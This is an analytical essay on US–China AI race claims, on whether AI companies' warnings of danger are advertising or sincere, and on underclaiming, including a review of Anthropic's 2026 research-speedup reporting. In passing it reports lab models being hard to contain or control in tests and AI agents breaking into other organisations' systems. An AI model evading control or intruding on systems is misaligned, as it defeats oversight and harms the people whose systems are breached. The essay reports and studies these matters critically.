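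The commission's forecast is hard to score, even though half of the decade it covers has passed. The United States later restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and American companies spent enormous sums on AI, so trends did change. If the United States stays ahead, the commission may have exaggerated the threat, or its warning may have worked. The missile gap was easier to judge, because American policy was not what kept the Soviet Union from building the missiles.

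In March 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead in AI is "not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI asked for federal policy to override state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material, and warned that the race would effectively be over if only Chinese developers could use such material. The claim about America's lead was a fair reading of the evidence. The warning about copyright was much weaker, because access to data is one of several things that determine who leads, and the United States had a large advantage in another, computing power.

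Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, has a different interest because it wants to sell more of them in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this the same day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang has argued that export controls mainly help Chinese chip makers such as Huawei by removing their strongest competitor. The controls look more pointless when Huawei seems closer to matching Nvidia.

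OpenAI and Nvidia both described China as very close while asking for different things. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between parties with different interests usually is, because both companies gain if Washington treats AI as a national priority. The Army, Navy and Air Force similarly disagreed about the missile gap, but all three overestimated it.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China's government is racing towards AGI or superintelligence, and that it has concentrated more on putting AI to use across the economy. He fears that American leaders could start such a race by acting as though they are already in one. His argument is strongest on what Chinese officials have said and funded in public. A secret programme would not appear in that record, but treating the possibility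 of a secret programme as evidence that one exists would repeat the reasoning about monasteries.

China's AI industry has also been more modest than its American rivals. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were playing down the prospect of soon overtaking the United States. They may have been right, but they also had reasons to sound weak, since they wanted better access to chips and would not want to provoke tighter controls.

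### Chips and models in 2026

Outsiders can check claims about AI more easily than they could check claims about missiles. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The research group puts it at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from the same month, estimates that this is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

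These figures imply that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

The gap in AI computing power looks bigger when comparing the two countries' largest sites than when comparing the countries as a whole. Mengying Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, a ratio of nearly five to one. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which a count of data centres in China would miss. The American government also can't learn from a chip count what China uses the chips for, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out.

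The gap between the US and China is unlikely to close soon, because China can't make enough good chips. Each AI chip needs fast memory, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times in 2026. Together, these projections imply that Nvidia's chips will provide about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

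The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion and uses it to argue against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. If Huawei were close to matching Nvidia, as Nvidia's argument suggests, those exports would matter much less.

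China is much closer to America in AI models than in chips. Its best models, whose weights anyone can download, score close to the leading American ones on many benchmarks, though they are some months behind overall. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while stressing America's lead in computing power. It was right about computing power but at least a year too early about the models.

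Benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful a model is, so customers' choices are useful evidence too. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the use of these models a security risk and wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

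Politicians who warn about China have an interest in making it look formidable. Companies such as Airbnb have no such interest, so when they choose a Chinese model over an American one, their choice is evidence that Washington did not invent the competition. It is weaker evidence about who leads, since a buyer may sensibly prefer a cheap model that is good enough to a better one that costs more. It also doesn't show whether the models are dangerous, which depends on what they might do inside a company's systems and how hard they would be to replace.

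### Which claims of a race survive

The claim that China is close behind in AI models is well supported, and OpenAI was right to make it. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that China is about to overtake the United States. China would have to do so with a fraction of the US's computing power, and the most specific forecast that it would catch up has already failed. China could still overtake the United States if its researchers find much more efficient methods, or if computing power turns out to matter less than it has so far.

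Claims about a race between governments to build AGI are the hardest to assess because they depend on what those governments intend. American analysts in 1957 were most wrong when they inferred what Soviet leaders must be building from what they thought those leaders wanted. Anyone who argues that China must be secretly racing because a rational rival would is making the same inference.

How much a safety rule would shrink the American lead over China depends on how long it would delay American companies. If the lead is six months and a testing requirement delays each new model by one month, the United States would still be five months ahead, even if China adopted no such rule. A year-long pause by American companies alone could give up the whole lead. Some people argue that the race is too close for the United States to adopt safety rules, and an exaggerated estimate of China's progress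 makes the testing requirement look as reckless as the pause.

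## Whether warnings about AI danger serve those who give them

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign. According to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

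Many people thought it was a marketing stunt anyway, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The armed services that inflated the missile gap were warning about another country's weapons, whereas an AI company that warns about AI is describing its own product. A frightening claim might therefore attract investors or drive customers away.

### Three ways to profit from a warning

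Critics accuse AI companies of three different things, and each would need different evidence.

| Charge | How the company would gain | What would support the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Investors and customers conclude that its models are very powerful | Money follows warnings even when there is no new model |
| Distraction | People pay less attention to the harm it already does | Concern about present harms falls as warnings spread |
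| Regulatory capture | Governments adopt rules that shut out its rivals | The company lobbies for licences and other costly requirements |

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. If a new law required a $20 million safety audit, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that on it, while a start-up that had raised $20 million would have nothing left.

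The charges can conflict, since a company that frightens lawmakers enough to get strict rules may also frighten investors, who want it to grow quickly.

### What "criti-hype" originally meant

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics rather than companies. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein. People who said that targeted Facebook messages had decided the 2016 American election were attacking the company, but they were also repeating its sales pitch to advertisers, that Facebook can change what people do.

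Sociologists had noticed that companies describe bad futures too. Richard Tutton's *Promising Pessimism* (2011) looked at the "futures to be avoided" in biotechnology, whereas most earlier research had looked at hopes. The legal safe harbour for forecasts gives American companies one reason to describe such futures.

By 2026, writers were using Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for companies' warnings about their own technology. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Vinsel had used the word for hype that a critic can spread by accident, without the company doing anything. The newer meaning raises the question of whether companies believe their own warnings.

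Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He mostly avoids the question of whether it is intentional. He jokes that an AI that could end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails", and points out that AI leaders gave similar warnings in 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more.

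Marx (2026), who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI bring AI companies press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat.

Some of the harshest critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Richard Seymour, who calls them advertising in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, also accepts that they are sincere but adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks futurist beliefs drive the laboratories more than money from share sales does.

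### Are people without a company as worried?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that all three charges are "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, company leaders were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be stupid. Alexander isn't neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity within years.

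Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is AI Impacts' 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. He reports that most respondents were academics, that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

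*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the previous year's survey, the median answer to a question with that wording was only 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. Researchers may have become more worried, but AI Impacts asks about extinction in several ways, so part of the difference between the two surveys could come from the wording.

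*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression, based on a separate survey also done in 2024. The survey asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named keeping AI under human control. More people named malicious use, misinformation or jobs, and 5% named hype. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks.

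These results can both be right. A researcher asked for the probability of extinction may write 10% without having worried about it before, while one asked for a worry will probably name something familiar. But anyone who really expected a 10% chance of extinction would presumably mention it, so the probabilities probably overstate how much the typical researcher worries. Neither survey is necessarily representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%.

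The advertising charge depends on whether company leaders give higher figures than people with nothing to sell. The table combines Alexander's examples with figures from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and the surveys. The figures refer to slightly different disasters, so small differences between them mean little.

| Who | Position | Chance of disaster |
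|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Mostly academics | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | Over 10% within a decade |
| Yoshua Bengio | University researcher | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–50% |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | About 50%, soon after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% |

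Amodei's figure is close to the researchers' mean and well below those of people who left OpenAI. We would expect the opposite if companies were inflating the danger to sell their models. The most worried employees may be more likely to leave, or people may give lower figures while they work for these companies. These individuals are also famous partly because they are worried, so they don't represent everyone in their position.

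Alexander goes too far in concluding that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than anyone else, because the survey figures he cites don't compare the two groups. He also describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned so that he could speak about the danger.

Outsiders share the fear, which shows that people can come to it without a commercial motive. But their agreement doesn't explain why a company chooses to publicise this belief and not others.

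### What the founders believed beforehand

Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, three years before he joined OpenAI and eight years before Anthropic existed. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a debate that October between Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried about whether competing organisations would cooperate on safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an early blog post in which Sam Altman wrote that a machine indifferent to people might wipe us out while pursuing some other goal.

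This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic's leaders made up the danger for its share sale. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar argument to Canadian parliamentarians (transcript on openparliament.ca). He called the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

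Selection could still link the belief to the money without anyone changing a forecast. Someone who expects AI to surpass human intelligence has more reason to fear it, and more reason to ask investors for $10 billion, than someone who expects a useful office tool. Founders of frontier developers would therefore tend to be more alarmed than other people, and investors would tend to fund them.

The fear also served as an argument for starting the companies, on the reasoning that if dangerous AI is coming anyway, careful people should build it first. Seymour notes that this fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, an adviser whom Amodei hired in 2017 proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept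 asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Incentive bias may therefore affect what company leaders conclude from the danger more than how large they say it is. The same 20% risk could be a reason to stop, to campaign for a treaty or to build AI before somebody worse does, and only the last makes a founder rich. Alexander's *Against SURA* rejects the policy "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" and defends a version of the last response, in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as open competition for dominance, in a humbler tone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people who think they are building something that might kill everyone need a very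 good reason not to stop.

### Would the warnings work as advertising?

Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Companies do not normally tell people that their product might kill them, and most of the industry hasn't copied the idea. If fear helped sell software, Microsoft would probably use it too, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI.

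The warnings have also coincided with public hostility to AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that people believed them. The polls don't show that the warnings caused the hostility, since Americans also dislike AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills.

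A warning about AI danger can work as advertising even if most people hate it, as long as the right people like it. ScheerPost (2026) argued in May that talking about danger might make people hate the industry, but it also stops them from saying that AI is neat, buggy and "not all that useful". Its example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The warning had a sound basis, and it may have been good publicity too.

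Warnings of extinction also give investors little reason to sell an AI company's shares. Suppose a share and a government bond each cost $100, and investors learn of a 10% chance that everyone will die. Both would be worthless in that case, so the news gives nobody a reason to sell the share and buy the bond. But if it also convinces investors that AI will be enormously powerful, they may expect higher profits in the other 90% of cases. By contrast, a warning that courts might ban the company's product would hurt the share but not the bond.

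Nobody appears to have measured whether warnings attract investment. Private companies raise money only a few times a year, often just after releasing a better model along with a warning about it. To separate the warning's effect from the model's, researchers could show investors the same description of a company with and without a warning. They could also look at share prices after a warning that came with no new product, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares until November 2026.

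Anthropic went public on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon resigned. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reported that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The warnings hadn't scared investors away, but that doesn't show that they helped, because Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly and would have attracted investors anyway.

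American law also requires companies to tell people who buy their shares about the main risks, so a warning in a prospectus is not voluntary advertising. But some disclosures both warn and advertise. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models". A regulator could read this as a warning of danger, while an investor could read it as a forecast of rapid growth.

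Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of listing, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. New shares often swing this much, so we can't tell from these movements how the report affected the price.

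The Axios report is more useful as evidence about sincerity. If executives were inflating the danger in public, we would expect employees to be calmer in private. Many of these employees were at least as alarmed as the executives sounded in public. Still, talking to a reporter isn't fully private, and employees with shares gain if people think their company has secret models far beyond its public ones.

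Employees also have better information. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out in September that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and get early signs of future ones months ahead. But outsiders can't check a warning based on a model they haven't seen.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leads people to ignore data centres and the use of AI in war. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* offers some evidence from European policy. It notes that a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president repeated the wording of an open letter on extinction that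 AI leaders had signed, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped design.

The sequence is consistent with the charge, but ChatGPT was released in between, giving officials other reasons to change their views on AI. In 2024 the European Union also adopted its AI Act, which includes rules on present harms such as discrimination and biometric surveillance.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. However, the participants saw only a few headlines, and officials with little time for AI, unlike ordinary readers, may have to choose which of these risks to address.

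Experts who worry about extreme outcomes often worry about ordinary ones too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. Even with practical safeguards, they still put five above 10%, including unemployment and environmental harm. The study counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures do not estimate the chance of extinction.

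### Who would gain from the proposed rules?

In the 1980s the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays were supported by both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. An AI safety rule could likewise have sincere supporters and still enrich someone. To judge the charge of regulatory capture, we need to look at what the companies have asked for.

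In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They gave up little by signing, because they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

Amodei went further in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and complained of "negative forces", according to Hendrix. If the companies hoped that fear would win them favourable rules, it was not working on Trump, who was best placed to grant them.

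On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

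Who gains depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both must stop at a fixed level until they can show safeguards, the rival may catch up while the leader waits. If both must work at half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's present position, so the lead lasts twice as long. A company that wants to protect its lead should therefore prefer a speed limit to a ceiling. Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to a ceiling, which would hurt a leading company more, provided that it was enforced and the leader could not show safeguards sooner than its rivals.

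The best evidence of what Anthropic wants from lawmakers is a bill it circulated confidentially in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the organisations that evaluate models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

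This is poor evidence for regulatory capture as critics usually describe it, because light rules do little to keep out small rivals. It does suggest another kind of self-interest, because the bill would have overridden some state laws, and a company selling shares has good reason to prefer one mild national law to many stricter ones. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

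In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues instead that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. That could happen even if nobody intended it.

### What people gave up to warn

A costly signal is a statement or act that would require a large sacrifice if it were insincere. Anyone can say that AI is dangerous without giving anything up, so a researcher who gives up a fortune to say it probably means it.

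Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. He was 75 and had already won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so he risked less than a younger researcher would have. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back such shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence of what he believed.

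Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars as well. The amount depends on details Alexander doesn't give, since people who leave a company usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest. Coxon resigned ten weeks before the largest share offering on record, which fits poorly with the idea that he was trying to raise the share price.

These sacrifices show only that the people who made them are sincere. They are not evidence about the companies those people left, and people have given up careers for beliefs that turned out to be false. Leaving can also bring rewards, such as a large audience and a new job warning about AI. We also hear much more about researchers who resign in alarm than about those who leave for better pay at another company.

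Staying at an AI company is harder to interpret. Hubinger says Anthropic is trying to prevent the disaster he fears, and someone who believed that could reasonably stay. But someone might also stay for the salary, or because, like most people, they find it easier to believe a job is right when it pays well.

### What safety advocates gain

In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, applied the same suspicion to AI researchers and their safety-minded colleagues. She argued that forecasts of early AGI attract more money than forecasts of late AGI. Her example of the general pattern was the Human Brain Project, whose founder had predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away. She also objected to secrecy, because nobody can check an organisation's claim that AGI is near if the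 organisation says that explaining why would help somebody build it.

Despite the title, Taylor did not think most people were consciously lying. She thought they were deceiving themselves, and that the field discouraged doubters by demanding that they propose a better way to build AGI. Her essay describes a plausible incentive but doesn't measure its effect. AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than most people expected, so her readers would have been wrong to conclude that AGI must be far away.

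Much of the money for AI safety work comes from a few wealthy donors. The largest funder has long been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is another major donor. Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

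Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so some of the money for warnings about AI comes from people who gain when AI companies succeed. An organisation that depends on such donors might criticise Anthropic less. But it has no obvious reason to play down the danger in general, since the donors give because they are worried about it.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon help some organisations more than others. A charity whose training programme takes five years to produce a researcher has little to offer a donor who expects AGI in two years, and would do better if donors expected it in ten. A group that organises protests can still appeal to donors who expect AGI in two years, because protests can start immediately. But if donors expected AGI next month, even that group would struggle to explain what a donation could achieve.

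Standing among peers may matter as much as money. Karpf says that practically everyone in the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around blogs about reasoning and AI. In a group this close, people who hear each other's estimates can easily mistake agreement for independent evidence. People also choose which groups to join. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The audience answered a slightly differently worded question over two years later, but most of them were probably worried already.

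Advocates also take a risk when they exaggerate. If they name a year and nothing happens, their opponents will remember it, and Jones already compares the industry's warnings to the boy who cried wolf. Claims that sound extreme can also put off the officials advocates need to persuade. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI's dangers are real but thinks that predicting doom may be counterproductive. Advocates can avoid much of this risk by giving a probability without a date. If they say there is a 20% chance of disaster, the fact that none has happened yet doesn't clearly prove them wrong.

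### What critics of the warnings gain

People who dismiss the danger have careers and audiences too. Marx has a podcast, and Zeteo published the essay behind a paywall. Jones wrote for Pull the Plug, a campaign against AI companies that asks its readers for donations. Academic critics compete with AI safety researchers for grants and policymakers' attention. O'Donovan and colleagues, who belong to a department that studies science and society, conclude that policymakers should work on the social risks of AI instead of speculating about future ones. Their data may well support this, but the conclusion also calls for more attention to their own subject.

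Vinsel has also criticised academics who condemn the harms of technology. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that they often study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet, instead of the things that are hurting people now. A scholar who writes about AI hype also benefits when AI is in the news.

Some who play down the risk of extinction have much more money at stake. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. He dismissed the danger before he founded the company, and Amodei described the danger before he founded his, so the money doesn't explain where either man's opinion came from.

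## Incentives to understate

Underclaiming means stating that a technology can do less, or will arrive later, than the evidence supports. People can have reasons besides money to underclaim about AI. In the earlier model of exaggeration, *g* is negative for someone who expects a bold claim to damage their credibility, lead to a new law or help a competitor. They do best by naming a later date or a smaller effect than they believe.

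### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists have tended to predict too little change, which the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so a colleague who reports something dramatic can look unscientific even when the evidence is good. The paper's examples include Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. It finds the low predictions particularly in the physical-science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

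In 2007 the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the IPCC's sea-level projections with satellite measurements from 1993 to 2006. The IPCC's best estimate was a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The French-language site Pieuvre mentions a 2009 review of hundreds of climate studies, which found several effects that scientists had underestimated and none that they had overestimated.

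Two errors in the IPCC's 2007 assessment suggest why caution felt safer. One volume projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because nobody could estimate it well. Another volume said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. The glacier claim became a scandal in 2010, and the IPCC had to withdraw it. The ice-sheet omission caused much less trouble, partly because the IPCC had stated it openly.

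The pattern doesn't hold for everything. In *IPCC model global warming projections have done much better than you think*, a post on the website Skeptical Science, dana1981 (2013) defends the IPCC's record on temperature. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, which was too high. The world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, partly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. Anyone counting underestimates therefore has to explain how they chose which projections to include.

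It is also hard to tell whether a low estimate comes from fear of sounding dramatic or from ordinary ignorance. Researchers who leave out a process they can't model will underestimate its effects, even if nobody would mind an alarming number. Private estimates that were higher than the published ones would be better evidence of social pressure.

### Underclaiming by AI researchers

In a 2022 paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Sam Bowman, then at New York University, argued that researchers in his own field who wanted to counter hype were citing the failures of outdated models as though current ones shared them. One example was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen programs that answered questions about a paragraph. When they added a distracting sentence to the paragraph that didn't change the right answer, the programs' average score fell from 75% to 36%.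 Much better models appeared from late 2018, but researchers kept citing the result as a fact about language technology in general.

A delay can cause a large error when a technology improves quickly. If models fail at a task 40% of the time in 2023 and the failure rate halves every year, it will be 5% in 2026. A writer who cites the 2023 figure that year makes current models look eight times as unreliable as they are, even without meaning to mislead.

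Bowman worried that underclaiming would damage researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for the harm more capable models could do. He later joined Anthropic, which benefits when people take AI's abilities seriously, but anyone can check his argument by comparing the dates of the models and the papers.

Experts may also keep quiet about how much they expect from AI. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked participants how likely such minds were to exist by 2040, and then to guess the median answer of the other experts in their own group. Some of the participants' pay depended on how accurate this guess was.

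| Group | Participants | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

Only the AI experts' gap of 18 percentage points was statistically significant, although the forecasting group was too small to test. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from voicing early dates, making those dates seem rarer than they are. Alternatively, they suggest that the AI experts may have thought that they had special insight or that their colleagues were too conservative.

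The experts may also have forgotten that people who expect digital minds soon were more likely to take part. This selection effect seems at least as plausible as social pressure, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds. The AI experts could have been right about their field and wrong only about who answered the survey. Consciousness is also an awkward subject for many scientists, so people who hesitate to predict conscious machines may be willing to predict AGI. Asking the same experts for estimates both anonymously and under their own names would test social pressure more directly.

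### What Anthropic said about its own speed

Companies have more concrete reasons to underclaim. A developer that calls its models dangerous invites regulation, and if a model later hurts somebody, the victim's lawyers can quote the warning to show the company knew of the danger. Explaining how it sped up its research may also teach its rivals to do the same. Anthropic's reporting in 2026 is an unusually good case to study because the company let outsiders compare what it had published with what it knew.

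The reports concerned how much AI was speeding up AI research. Faster research could leave people less time to make each new model safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

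The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a doubling was also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and a reader told "not yet" would probably assume a comfortable margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

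After eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, most of METR's team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them, and that they guessed AI caused about 80% of the increase. On those estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

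Anthropic's "not yet" was therefore defensible on METR's central figures, which also describe the company as it was three months after the July models. The August report's main fault was that it left out Anthropic's view that it might already have passed 2.

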